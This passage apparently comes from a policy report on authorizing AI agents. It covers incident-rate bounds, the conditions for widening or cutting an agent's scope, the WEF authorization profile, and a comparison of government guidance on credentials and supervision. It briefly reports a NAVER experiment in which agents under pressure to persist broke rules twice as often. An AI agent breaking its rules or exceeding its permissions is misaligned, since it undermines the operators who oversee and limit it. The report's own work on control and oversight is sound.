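Suppose an agent has 1,500 clean hours of answering questions, and the operator then lets it issue refunds. After 100 clean hours of that work, the upper bound for refunds is 0.03, or 15 times the bound for answering questions. An operator who combined all 1,600 hours would get a bound of about 0.0019 and wrongly conclude that refunds were well tested.

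### When to reassess, widen or cut scope

IMDA recommends a review after technical changes, such as a new model or tool, and after changes in the business, the agent's performance or the law. An incident, a near miss or a supplier's change to its own system should also prompt one.

The framework gives small prompt changes as an example of what may need only a light review. This is too lenient for changes that affect when an agent stops or what it may ignore, which deserve a full review. In the NAVER experiment, pressure to persist doubled the rate at which agents broke rules.

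Before widening an agent's scope, the operator should have:

- enough incident-free hours on comparable work to support the required rate
- test results showing that reviewers catch planted errors
- a successful shutdown drill
- a fresh check for catastrophic outcomes under the wider permissions.

The operator should set these conditions before the trial, so that nobody lowers them after seeing the results. It should also relax only one limit at a time. If an agent gets a new tool and twice the running time in the same week, an incident will be harder to explain.

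GovTech similarly released its coding agents in stages. In October 2025, it made two agents available to its own employees only, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase, it built central logging and a list of approved tool connections. It then began a wider release that will include developers at other government agencies and, later, contractors.

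Cutting an agent's scope should need much less evidence than expanding it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. For minor incidents, an operator can compare the count with the assumed rate. At 0.002 incidents per hour, the expected count over 500 hours is one, and the chance of three or more is only about 8%. Three minor incidents in that time are therefore a good reason to cut the agent's hours or permissions while someone investigates, and a single serious incident is enough to justify the same response.

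### The World Economic Forum's authorization profile

The World Economic Forum proposes recording these decisions in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each agent needs a separate profile for each workflow. The organization must complete the relevant parts of the profile and get them approved before the agent moves from design to preparation, and again before it moves from preparation to live use.

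The entries below apply the seven-section profile to the version of Deployment C that watches a production system for 710 hours a month and repairs it for 10.

| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and scope | Finds and repairs faults in one production system, and never changes backups |
| Operating context | Runs all month, can affect customer records, and has an engineer on call |
| Authority and consequential events | May read logs freely, needs approval to install a fix, and may not delete records |
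| Controls and enforcement | Has a read-only credential, plus a repair credential that expires after two hours |
| Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Needs 1,500 clean hours of comparable repairs before it can install minor fixes alone |
| Monitoring, incidents and change log | Records blocked actions, spending, incidents and the model version |
| Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Needs approval from the system's owner and a risk manager, every quarter and after any new model |

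Passing the promotion gate would take a very long time at 10 hours of repairs a month. The company could pass it sooner by practicing repairs on a realistic copy of the system, but it would have to show that the copy was similar enough to the real system for those hours to count.

The profile's main strength is that it names who is responsible for each decision and links wider authority to evidence. The organization must set the thresholds itself. None of the seven headings is dedicated to run duration, so an operator should add the maximum run length, the checkpoint interval and the total agent-hours. The World Economic Forum describes the profile as an early contribution toward a standard and expects to revise it.

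### Approving an agent with open-ended tasks

Writing a profile is harder for a general office assistant than for an agent that runs one workflow, because whoever approves the assistant doesn't know what tasks people will give it. An employee may ask it to summarize a report in the morning and cancel a supplier's contract in the afternoon.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) caution that governing even a single agent is not a solved problem, because researchers often disagree about how to control its failures or measure how often they occur. An approver therefore can't look up a reliable failure rate for each task an assistant might receive.

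If the assistant has summarized reports for 1,500 hours without an incident, the 3/N bound from those hours is almost no evidence of how safely it would cancel contracts. A new kind of request can change the risk even when the model and its tools stay the same, so no technical trigger would start a reassessment.

An operator can approve a general assistant's permissions and budgets instead of its tasks. The operator would set these limits so that the company could tolerate the worst result of any request, and would require separate approval for any action beyond them. For example, the assistant could draft a cancellation notice but not send it without approval. These limits make the assistant less useful, and the operator still has to find harmful combinations of permitted actions. The operator could instead approve each kind of task separately, which allows wider permissions but turns the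 general assistant into a collection of specialized ones.

Approval becomes harder when the assistant deals with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organization, systems shared by several organizations under agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. In the first, a company can shut down every agent. In the other two, it can revoke its own assistant's access but can't stop another company's agent from acting on a message the assistant has already sent.

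### How government guidance differs

The joint guidance and Singapore's framework agree on most technical controls. They differ more on which work agents should do.

| | Joint guidance from CISA, NSA and partners | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable work | Only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks | Depends on an assessment of risks and benefits |
| Access | The minimum for the task, checked at every request | The minimum for the task, and as a rule no more than the authorizing person has |
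| Time | Credentials that expire with the job, and controls that interrupt long tasks | Authority that ends with the session or at a set time |
| Supervision | Human approval for high-impact actions, with continuous monitoring | Human approval at significant points, with checks on whether reviewers remain effective |

The joint guidance's advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is the simplest protection against severe harm, and it suits an organization with little experience of them. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance, which describes in detail how to approve high-impact actions and notes that agents already work in critical infrastructure. Singapore's framework is closer to current practice. Its examples include payroll, recruitment and analyzing bank customers' wealth, all of which involve sensitive data. However, an organization that follows it has to judge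 for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Singapore's IMDA also gives more attention to the weaknesses of human supervision. It considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so it recommends measuring reviewers' response times and rejections. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance is stricter about credentials, with requirements such as a new proof of identity before every privileged request.

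Neither document sets a maximum run duration or gives a method for choosing a review interval. Singapore's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is to avoid leaving it unsupervised for "extended periods". A single time limit would suit few deployments, but without either a limit or a method, an operator could follow all the advice on credentials and still let an agent work for a month between reviews, as long as its access was renewed on time.
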